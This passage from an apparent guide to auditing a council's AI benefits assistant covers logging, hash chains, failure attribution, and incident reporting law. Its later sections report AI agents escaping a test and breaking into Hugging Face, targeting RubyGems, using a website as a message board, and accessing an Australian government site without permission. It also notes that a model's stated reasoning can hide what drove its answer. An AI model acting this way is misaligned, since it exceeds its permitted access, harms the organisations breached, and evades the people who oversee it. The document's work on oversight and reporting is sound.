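| Output | The full text the user saw | What the assistant advised |
| Human edits and approvals | The text before and after, who approved it and when | Whether a person introduced or missed the mistake |

Logs that keep only outputs are much less useful for finding the cause of a failure than full records. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs of three AI agent systems and used language models to find the step that caused each failure. With full records, the best method that worked from the log alone found the right step in 30% of cases and the responsible part of the system in 66%. With only the outputs, those figures fell to 17% and 54%. Removing just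 the inputs lowered the score for steps almost as much, to 19%.

The log should also cover changes to the system. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version and instructions the customer's chat used, and who had approved them. In many organisations these facts are scattered across configuration files, test records and emails. Ojewale and colleagues propose recording approvals and exceptions in the same log as technical events, and giving each model, dataset and installation an identifier that connects the entries. They built a small open-source library to show that this is feasible, but they haven't tested whether it helps investigators solve real cases.

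Logging approvals takes particular care. In the compliance software that Kekatos and colleagues examined, one click could copy one answer across several questions, and the software logged each copy separately. An auditor who counted entries would think people had reviewed far more than they had. The log should record each human action once and mark the copies as automatic.

### One entry from the benefits assistant

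In this invented entry, a caseworker has refused a claim and uses the assistant to draft part of the letter.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | 48,211 |
| Time | 3 June, 14:05:12 |
| User role | Caseworker, code 17 |
| Input | Details of claim 3092; "Draft the paragraph on how to ask for a review. Letter dated 3 June." |
| Model and prompt version | Model 4.2, instructions version 31, randomness setting 0.2 |
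| Documents retrieved | "Asking for a review", version 3, page 2: "within two months of the date of the letter" |
| Tool actions | Date calculator: 3 June plus two months = 3 August |
| Output | "You can ask us to review this decision until 3 August. You can write, phone or visit our office." |
| Human edits | Caseworker 17 deleted "or visit our office" |
| Approvals | Caseworker 17 clicked "Accept" at 14:05:24; team leader 4 approved the letter at 15:20:40 |
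| Previous fingerprint | 7c1e…a904 |
| This entry's fingerprint | e25b…613f |

The software closes the entry when the letter goes out. Later events, such as a complaint, get new entries that refer to number 48,211.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

The last two fields make changes to the log detectable. A hash function, H, turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256, a standard hash function designed to make it practically impossible to find two texts with the same hash.

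Each entry's hash also depends on the one before:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is the content of entry i, h_{i−1} is the previous entry's hash, and ‖ means joining the two end to end.

1. The first entry has no predecessor, so the software joins its content to a fixed starting word. It stores the resulting hash, h_1, with the entry.
2. For the second entry, the software joins h_1 to the new content and stores the hash of both as h_2. It continues in the same way for every later entry.
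3. To check the log, an auditor recalculates every hash from the beginning and compares it with the stored one. The first mismatch shows where the chain breaks.

A toy version with numbers shows why. Suppose the "hash" is the last two digits of 7 times the previous hash plus the new entry, starting from 0. The entries 12, 30 and 45 then give the hashes 12, 14 and 43. If someone later changes the 30 to 31, the second hash should be 15, but the log still contains 14. If he changes that too, the third hash should be 50, but the log contains 43. He has to replace every later hash to hide the change. (Real hash functions are far harder to fool than this one.)

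Someone who controls the whole log can do that, and the new chain will look intact. The defence is to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere else. An auditor who already has the 43 can tell that the log was changed if it now ends in 50. Ojewale and colleagues suggest using outside timestamping services and digital signatures for this purpose. The council could simply have the provider send it the latest hash every evening.

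An outside copy also protects the end of the log. They write that an auditor can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has cut the log short, but this works only if the auditor knows what the last hash should be, because a log missing its final 100 entries is still a valid chain.

Even an intact chain doesn't prove that the log is complete or accurate. It can be intact when the software never recorded a conversation, or recorded the wrong name because two caseworkers share a login. The council can look for missing records by comparing the log with a separate count. If the claims system shows 1,200 pieces of advice in a day and the log has 1,170, then 30 are missing (invented figures).

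### Tracing a wrong deadline

The claimant who received the letter of 3 June asked for a review on 20 July, and the council refused because she was too late. Since 1 April, claimants in this invented scheme have had only one month to ask for a review, so her real deadline was 3 July. The investigator reads entry 48,211 from the beginning to find the first place where the mistake appears.

| Where the mistake began | Document retrieved | Assistant's output | Letter sent |
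|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated document | Two months | 3 August | 3 August |
| Model error | One month | 3 August | 3 August |
| Caseworker's edit | One month | 3 July | 3 August |

The investigator needs a log that includes the documents the model used and the model's draft, as well as the final letter. With the documents, she can tell whether an error came from an outdated document or from the model, and comparing the draft with the final letter shows whether a caseworker introduced it while editing.

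In this case the document gives a period of two months, which the date calculator added correctly. The caseworker's edit didn't change the deadline. An earlier entry about a system change shows that a member of staff uploaded version 4 of the document on 1 April but didn't withdraw version 3, so the assistant could still retrieve it.

The order of events doesn't prove what caused the mistake, since the model might have written "3 August" whatever the document said. To check, the investigator reruns the request on a separate copy of the system, with the same model and instructions. The assistant gives 3 August in 19 of 20 runs with version 3 of the document, and 3 July in all 20 runs with version 4. This is strong evidence that version 3 caused the mistake, although 20 runs without an error are still consistent with an error rate of up to 14%. The council can run this test only if its contract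 requires the provider to keep old model versions available.

The investigator can then search the log for other letters based on version 3. She finds 46, including 9 to claimants whose real deadline hasn't passed. The council can warn those 9 and accept late requests from the rest.

The log doesn't show why nobody caught the mistake. The caseworker accepted the paragraph after 12 seconds, but she may have read it and not known about the new rule, so someone has to ask her.

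The council can also use the log to check its claims about caseworkers. Suppose benefits officers review a random sample of 1,000 logged pieces of eligibility advice and find that 50 were wrong, and that caseworkers overrode 30 of those 50. That is a rejection rate of 60%, and even with only 50 cases, the true rate is very unlikely to reach the required 90%.

### How well software can find the faulty step

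Some AI products divide work among several agents, with one searching the web, for example, and another doing the calculations. Their logs can run to more than 100 steps, and researchers have tested whether language models can find the step where a failure began.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent AI systems. Three experts marked the decisive error in each, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. The study then tested whether GPT-4o could identify the agent and the step responsible. Its best accuracy for agents was 53.5%, when it was given the whole log at once. Its best accuracy for steps was 14.2%, when it was given the log one step at a time. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, its accuracy for steps was close to zero.

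Newer methods do much better on the same failures. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) had a model map which steps used the results of earlier ones, then work backwards through the map. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also traces how a mistake spreads from step to step.

| Study | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
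|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, May 2025 | All 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues, August 2026 | Automatically generated systems, at most 10 steps | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues, August 2026 | One hand-built system, up to 130 steps | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Deng and colleagues, October 2026 | All 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |

Bakish and colleagues also report that their method came within three steps of the error in 84% of cases, but three steps is a wide margin in a log with at most ten.

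Changing the layout of the log, without adding any information, can make a model more accurate. When Bakish and colleagues grouped each agent's consecutive steps together, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 20.6% to 48.4%. The newer Claude Opus 5 gained only 2.4 points, perhaps because it could already work out the structure.

Much higher scores usually come from planted errors. The test collection Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs. Its makers inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the runs that then failed, a method described in *ReCast* (2026). In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that found the right step in 90.9% of the collection's text-based runs. When they trained and tested it on natural failures from Chen and colleagues' collection, it found the right step in 27.1% of them.

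Xu and Gao (2026) offer a likely explanation in *Auditing Failure Attribution*. For two systems in Who&When Pro, they trained a simple word-based program that looked at the reasoning in each step and couldn't compare it with anything earlier. The program still found the planted error in 95% to 100% of runs, so planting an error evidently leaves traces in the wording. In another collection, a similar program found 65.7% of planted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of planted errors and 54.5% of natural ones. If a vendor claims 90% accuracy, a council should therefore ask whether the errors were planted.

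People don't always agree on the answer either. Zhang and colleagues' experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own first labels. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats such disagreement as reasonable, because experts can differ on how the system should have done the task.

For a single complaint, software can suggest where to look, but a benefits officer should decide. Software is more dependable for spotting patterns. Although GPT-4o was often wrong about individual failures, Zhang and colleagues' three methods all correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in the hand-built system. This would help a provider decide what to repair first.

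### EU rules on logging

The EU's AI Act requires logs for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for essential benefits. The assistant would probably count as high-risk if a council in the EU used it to advise caseworkers, but a public chatbot that only explains the rules might not.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The Act doesn't specify which data other systems must record, as appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes.

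Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law says otherwise (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, according to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance notes. Six months would be too short for the benefits assistant. In the earlier example of the tenant whose sister moved in, the council noticed the overpayment after 30 weeks, by which time the conversation could already be gone. The council should keep its logs at least until claimants can no longer challenge a decision. (Duties to notify the authorities of serious incidents are separate.)

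None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to apply to stand-alone systems such as the assistant from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems in products that EU safety law already regulates (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

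One of the missing standards is ISO/IEC 24970, which sets out common requirements for logging events in AI systems and a model for organising the information. Adam Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reports that it had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives 14 June 2027 as the planned date for the European edition, and a companion European standard, prEN 18229-1, is due two weeks earlier. If both are published on time, providers of stand-alone systems will have less than six months to adapt. They may be late, since the European standards bodies missed their April and August 2025 deadlines for the Act's high-risk standards. By October 2026, those bodies had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline.

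### Cost, volume and privacy

Storage is cheap. If each public conversation takes up 50 kilobytes with its documents, 40,000 of them need 2 gigabytes a month (invented figures). Staff time costs more. Zhang and colleagues' experts spent 84 hours on 184 failures, about 27 minutes each. At that rate, 40 investigations a month would take 18 hours, and the council's cases may take longer because someone also has to speak to the claimant. The council can weigh these costs against the consequences of repeating a mistake it never traced, such as the other 46 letters with the wrong deadline.

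Even among many records, an investigator can use the claim number to find the relevant entry. Software can also check every entry against simple rules. A daily search for withdrawn or outdated documents would have found version 3 in use on the first day. Grouping similar conversations, as with usage records, can reveal patterns but won't explain an individual case.

Privacy is a harder problem. Ojewale and colleagues advise organisations to log as little personal content as possible and to prefer data about a conversation, such as its time and length, to the text itself. But Chen and colleagues' results show how much harder failures are to trace without the inputs. One compromise is to keep the text in a separate store that few people are authorised to read, and to put only its hash in the chain. The council can then delete text it no longer needs without breaking the chain. The software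 should add a random string to each text before hashing it, and delete the string along with the text. Otherwise, someone could work out a short entry, such as a date of birth, by hashing every possibility.

The log should protect the privacy of staff too. Managers could use times like the 12 seconds in entry 48,211 to rank caseworkers by how long they look at advice. Caseworkers would soon start leaving the panel open for longer, which would make the log unreliable as evidence without helping claimants. The council should allow access to the records only for investigations and audits, and log each time someone opens them.

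### Whether a model's stated reasoning explains its answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but logging this as the explanation for a failure is risky because it can leave out what influenced the answer. In a 2023 study, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with worked examples in which the right answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, but the reasons they gave almost never mentioned the pattern.

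Stated reasoning can still help to locate a mistake. Three language models found between 56% and 59% of the faulty steps in one agent system's logs, but when Xu and Gao removed the stated reasoning, those shares fell by 42 to 46 percentage points. The errors had been planted, which changed the recorded reasoning, so the benefit may be smaller for errors that occur naturally.

Investigators should therefore log the reasoning, label it as the model's own account and test whatever it suggests by changing the suspected cause and running the system again. In Chen and colleagues' study, however, such reruns raised the share of correctly identified steps only from 30.3% to 33.3%. In the deadline case, the assistant's reasoning might have read "Claimants have two months to ask for a review." An investigator who had only that sentence would probably blame the model, and version 3 would stay in use.

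## Collecting incident reports and learning from them

An audit trail can explain a failure only after someone has noticed it. The council found the other 46 letters with the wrong deadline because one claimant asked for a review in July. If she had not asked, the council might still be using the outdated document.

Incident reports are the council's main evidence on its fourth claim, that the benefits assistant contributes to harm in no more than 1 conversation in 10,000. Near misses belong in the same system because they tend to have the same causes as incidents but happen more often, and they give the council a chance to repair a fault before it costs anyone money.

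### The procedure

1. Define what counts. A busy caseworker should be able to apply the definition in seconds. If the assistant contributed to a lost payment or a missed deadline, that is an incident, and if someone caught the mistake in time, it is a near miss. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, similarly separates an "AI incident", which does actual harm, from an "AI hazard", which could do harm, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). The council should also accept reports of any wrong answer, because the person who reports it may not know what happened next.
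2. Open easy channels. Tenants need a button beside every answer, and a phone number and postal address for people who have stopped using the chatbot. The button should attach the conversation number, so that the investigator can find the log entry. Caseworkers need a button in their own panel. An outside researcher or the provider may discover a problem first, so the council should also publish a contact address that staff check several times a day.
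3. Protect reporters. A caseworker who pasted a wrong paragraph into a letter may be the only person who knows about it. If she expects a reprimand, she will quietly correct the letter, and a colleague will make the same mistake next week. The council should promise in writing not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake they report, and should state the exceptions, such as fraud. It should also promise tenants that a report won't affect their claim.
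4. Triage. A benefits officer reads each report within one working day. She looks first for anyone who could still lose money, then for signs that the same fault is affecting other people.
5. Find the causes. The investigator saves the log entries before anyone changes the system, reruns the request and talks to the people involved. There is usually more than one cause. In the deadline case, the outdated document produced the mistake, and then a caseworker and a team leader both let it through.
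6. Fix the damage and the fault. The council corrects the decisions of everyone affected, then repairs the system and tests the repair. An email that reminds caseworkers to check deadlines may work for a week. Software that withdraws old documents automatically will keep working.
7. Tell reporters what changed. A short message is enough, such as "You told us about a wrong date. We have removed the old document and written to 46 other people." People who never hear back tend to stop reporting.

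These invented reports show how triage could work.

| Report | Category | First step |
|---|---|---|
| A claimant asked for a review too late because her letter gave the wrong date | Incident | Accept her request and search for other letters with the same date rule |
| A team leader spotted the same mistake before the letter went out | Near miss | Correct the letter and run the same search |
| The assistant gave a tenant the wrong opening hours, but she phoned before travelling | Near miss | Correct the source |
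| A tenant complains about an answer that a benefits officer finds to be right | Neither | Explain the rule and check whether the wording confused her |

The first two reports describe the same fault, and it was a matter of luck which letter reached a claimant. A council that investigated only incidents that caused harm would ignore the second report and might wait months for the first.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

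In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood which altitude was safe on the approach to the airport. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody passed the warning on to other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started an incident reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA had NASA, which has no power to punish them, collect the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

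NASA's analysts read each report and may phone the reporter with questions. They remove names and other identifying details before adding reports to a public database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, they alert the people who can fix it. They publish lessons from other reports in a monthly newsletter.

The FAA has agreed not to use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. Reporting can also protect pilots if the FAA learns of a violation in some other way. A pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid the penalty, as long as the violation was unintentional and the FAA hasn't found another one in the previous five years.

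The council can copy most of this. It could ask a university or a tenants' organisation to receive caseworkers' reports, remove the names and pass on the rest. Confidentiality is harder to keep in an office of 60 people, where a manager may recognise a caseworker from the details of one claim. Several councils that use the same assistant could share a scheme, which would make individuals harder to identify and let each council learn about faults that others had found.

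### Public collections of cases

The council can use incidents from elsewhere to decide what to test before its own tenants run into the same problem. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, collects news stories and other accounts that people submit, and its editors group the ones about the same event. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 new incidents in it for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find events in news articles, so it has many more cases, but people check them less.

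Both collections depend heavily on the press. A car crash or a fake video of a politician makes the news, while a letter with the wrong deadline usually doesn't. If a council searched either collection for benefits chatbots and found little, that would mainly reflect what journalists write about.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gets reports from manufacturers of medical devices, who must by law report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and from doctors and patients, who can report voluntarily. It receives over two million device reports a year, but many are incomplete, and the same event can appear more than once. The system also works better for a pump that stops than for an AI product that slowly becomes less accurate, because a gradual decline may not produce a single event to report.

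Official reporting schemes have also missed important cases at AI companies. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, points out that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI firms' own announcements, and companies that AI agents had broken into. Several places already had reporting laws by then.

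### Why counts are not rates

The number of reports depends on how many failures happen, how many people notice them and how many of those people report them. In an invented example, the assistant gives 4,000 wrong answers in a month and tenants report 1% of them, or 40. The council then adds a report button, and the provider halves the number of wrong answers to 2,000. Tenants now report 5% of them, so the number of reports rises to 100 even though the assistant has improved. A manager who had promised to reduce the number of reports would then have an incentive to remove the button.

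A rate also needs a denominator, the number of times people used the product. The council knows that it handles 40,000 conversations a month, but the public collections rarely include how often people used the system that a news story describes. The 56% rise in the AI Incident Database could reflect more dangerous products, more use of AI or more interest from journalists. NASA and the FDA warn people not to calculate how common an event is from their reports alone.

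Confirmed reports set a minimum for the number of harmful conversations. The harm claim allows 12 in three months, so 13 confirmed cases in that period would refute it. Five confirmed cases would not show that the claim was true, since there could be others that nobody reported.

### Estimating how many cases nobody reported

Two separate groups of reporters can give the council an idea of what it is missing. Suppose that tenants report 60 wrong answers from the public chatbot in one month. Caseworkers, who discover wrong answers while they deal with claims and phone calls, report 50. A benefits officer confirms that the answers were wrong, matches the reports by conversation number and finds 10 cases on both lists. (These figures are invented.)

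Together the lists contain 60 + 50 − 10 = 100 different wrong answers. Tenants reported 10 of the 50 that caseworkers found, or 20%. If tenants report 20% of all wrong answers, their 60 reports come from a total of about 300:

estimated total = tenants' reports × caseworkers' reports ÷ cases on both lists = 60 × 50 ÷ 10 = 300

That is 0.75% of 40,000 conversations, and it means about 200 of the wrong answers went unreported. Biologists call this method capture-recapture. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch some, mark and release them, then count how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

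The estimate is sensitive to chance because the overlap is small. If 7 cases had appeared on both lists, the estimate would be about 430, and if 13 had, it would be about 230.

A larger problem is that the formula assumes the two groups notice cases independently. Both are more likely to notice a striking mistake, such as a weekly payment of £9,000, than a subtle one, such as a deadline that is a month too late. The invented figures below show how 650 wrong answers could produce the same two lists.

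| Kind of mistake | Wrong answers | Tenants' reports | Caseworkers' reports | On both lists | Estimate from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striking | 50 | 20 | 20 | 8 | 50 |
| Subtle | 600 | 40 | 30 | 2 | 600 |
| All | 650 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 300 |

Most of the mistakes noticed by both tenants and caseworkers are striking ones, and this overlap makes both groups seem good at noticing mistakes in general. The formula therefore underestimates how many they missed. Estimating each kind of mistake separately corrects this in the example, but real mistakes don't divide so neatly, and an overlap of 2 is too small for a reliable estimate.

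The estimate can also be too high. A tenant who has reported a mistake through the chatbot may see no need to phone the council as well, so fewer cases appear on both the tenants' list and the caseworkers' list. This overlap also shrinks if the officer fails to recognise that two reports are about the same conversation.

The estimate leaves out mistakes that neither group could notice. In the earlier survey example, a random check of conversations pointed to about 4,000 wrong answers in February. If the two lists also came from February, the estimate of 300 would cover fewer than one in ten of those. For something as common as wrong answers, the council should trust the random check.

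Capture-recapture is more useful for rare harm, because a random check of 400 conversations would almost certainly miss a harm that occurs once in 10,000. The council could match tenants' complaints about missed deadlines against the late requests in its claims system, and treat the result as a rough estimate that is probably too low.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its outcome. An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

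- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report such incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced draft guidance on this article in September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November. The draft wasn't binding and lacked some examples that the Commission planned to add. It was also written before the EU postponed its rules on high-risk systems, when the reporting duty was due to start in August 2026.

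The draft interprets "indirectly" broadly. If an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment, the incident counts even though a person made the final decision. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), a law firm's summary, takes this as a sign that the Commission wants a broad reporting duty. A caseworker's approval therefore wouldn't excuse the provider of the benefits assistant from reporting.

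But the draft sets a much higher threshold for fundamental rights. It would require reports only of breaches that significantly interfere with those rights on a large scale, such as a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. If the assistant kept advising caseworkers to refuse people with foreign names, its provider would probably have to report it. The 47 letters with the wrong deadline would probably not qualify, although each could cost a claimant several hundred pounds. The council therefore needs a wider definition of an incident than the one in the Act.

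Deployers also have duties under the Act. For example, a council in the EU that identified a serious incident would have to tell the provider immediately, then the authorities. In the draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the provider didn't answer within another 24 hours, the council would take over the provider's reporting duties.

While a provider investigates, the Act also requires it to tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. The draft gives changes to log files as an example. According to Latham & Watkins, a provider that breaks the reporting rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its yearly global turnover, whichever is higher.

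Separate laws cover the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55 of the AI Act requires them to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that no federal law in the United States clearly requires companies to report when an AI agent breaks out of a test and into someone else's computers. The reporting duties in the United States therefore come mainly from the states.

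| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days after learning of the incident; 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a serious incident that is also a widespread infringement | Waiting for the postponed high-risk rules |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | The Commission can enforce it since 2 August 2026 |
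| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Both take effect at the beginning of 2027 |

Article 73 allows a provider to send an incomplete first report, which makes the short deadlines easier to meet. A council that had to establish the cause before reporting would often miss them.

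The New York and Illinois laws use essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident as California's. A shorter reporting deadline makes no difference to incidents outside that definition. Fischer and Presta consider the definition narrow and write that none of the known cases in which AI agents broke out of their test environments has clearly met it.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in

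In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI made the incident public, reported it to the AI Office and let outside investigators examine it. Californian officials said the break-in fell below the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI.

Lawyers disagree about whether EU law required the report. Fischer and Presta argue that the Act's definition of a serious incident may not cover the break-in, because nobody died or was injured and it didn't disrupt critical infrastructure, breach fundamental rights or seriously harm property. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but they aren't binding. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the break-in reportable but warns that future incidents may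 not be.

The Act's exemption for research is also disputed. The agents were taking part in an internal test, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that some lawyers think the exemption puts such tests outside the AI Office's authority. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases. Rules that excluded tests would not have covered the best-known incident of the year.

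OpenAI has not reported every incident. In September, independent researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had sent no formal report about it. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' more serious allegations. It also didn't report that its agents had used a German-language website as a message board. Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. The threshold is so unclear that it could do so without breaking the law.

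The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). The Commission first used these powers that month, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

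According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model got into the systems of three other organisations without permission. The two companies had volunteered some documents, but the AI Office found these inadequate and sent formal requests for information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and how they had changed their safety practices since.

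By November the Commission still had to ask the companies how many incidents there had been. A reporting duty that covered near misses and tests would have given it at least a first count. Martino Lena adds that access to documents isn't enough, because developers also decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing. She wants a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible. Incident reports have the same problem, because when developers decide which incidents are serious, the authorities don't hear about the rest.

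### How Australia learned of a breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

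| Stage | Dates, in Australian time | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to a record at OpenAI | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the first response by government staff | 10 to 11 September | Almost 36 hours |
| From the email to the Prime Minister's office and national cybersecurity officials | From 10 September | 9 days |

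OpenAI sent its email to an address that the agency responsible for Medicare had set up for security tips from the public. Staff found it during a daily inbox check. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it notified the government was unacceptable (Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026)). The government wasn't confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing, almost two weeks after the email.

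OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the breach and for the company's response. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before completing its investigation. An incomplete report in August would have let Australia close the website a month earlier.

A 72-hour deadline that started on 12 August would have run out on 15 August, and a 15-day deadline on 27 August, two weeks before the email. But the state laws probably wouldn't have covered this breach, since it put nobody's life in danger. They also wouldn't have helped if OpenAI had reported only to an American state's authorities and nobody there had told Australia.

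The longest delay was the weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach, which it found in a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs. Only better monitoring at the time, not a reporting deadline, could have shortened that delay. If a law counts the deadline from when a company becomes aware of an incident, the company has less reason to look hard for incidents unless the law also requires monitoring.

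The council can also learn from the Australian side. It should give the provider the name and phone number of someone who can switch off the assistant, with a deputy for nights and weekends. It should test this with a practice call twice a year.

### Mandatory or voluntary reporting

Voluntary reporting has produced useful information about AI. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a voluntary system for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases where its models behave in unintended ways. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months, including events that no reporting law clearly covered. The company was also introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

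However, a company that reports voluntarily can choose what to leave out and when to publish. OpenAI published its six reports five days after the independent researchers published their findings on RubyGems. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. Competitors that stay silent may also look safer than a company that discloses its failures.

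Mandatory reporting gives every company the same duty and lets a regulator compare them. It works best for events that an outsider can recognise, such as a death or a break-in, because hiding one is risky for the company. It works less well for near misses, because often only the people involved know about them, and the threat of a fine can persuade them to keep quiet. Albanese said that Australia's inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. That may be justified, but the next company that discovers a breach nobody else has noticed will weigh that risk when deciding whether to report it.

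The European draft guidance also raises the concern that a reporting duty without a threshold would swamp authorities with reports that need no action. NASA can handle 100,000 reports a year only because it has expert analysts to read them. A regulator with a handful of staff could receive thousands of near-miss reports and overlook an important one.

GovAI's brief proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also proposes requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases and piloting "safe harbor" protections to encourage companies to report early and candidly. Developers would have to plan how to fix their failures, with checks that they do so, and the lessons would be shared across the industry. The EU's present rules don't require developers to share lessons routinely, so another company could repeat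 the mistakes that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

Aviation's record supports combining mandatory and voluntary reporting, although it doesn't settle how to do this for AI. Airlines have to report accidents, and a voluntary system run by NASA collects mistakes that did no damage. The individuals who report to NASA want to protect their licences. A promise of confidentiality may be less persuasive to an AI company, which has lawyers, shareholders and rivals. But an AI company also keeps logs that an inspector can search, whereas a pilot's misunderstanding may leave no trace. A safe harbour for companies should therefore require them to preserve their logs and should end if an inspector finds that they withheld a case.

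The council can apply the same combination on a small scale, without waiting for any of these laws. Its contract can require the provider to report within 24 hours any incident that could affect tenants, including incidents at other councils, and to send a first report before it knows the cause. The council can also require team leaders to report confirmed harm. For near misses, it should rely on caseworkers' goodwill and protect those who come forward, because a caseworker who catches a wrong date before the letter goes out can correct it and tell nobody.

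## Combining the evidence into a decision

By the end of a pilot, the council has evidence from all six methods, and the results conflict. Tenants and caseworkers like the benefits assistant, and few people have reported harm. But caseworkers often follow its advice when it is wrong, and many tenants leave without the correct next step. The council has to decide whether to release the assistant, restrict it or withdraw it.

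### Setting the findings against the claims

The assessor gives each of the four claims a row in a table and records in the last column what new result would change the verdict. This column should be filled in before anyone runs another test, because a disappointing result is then harder to explain away.

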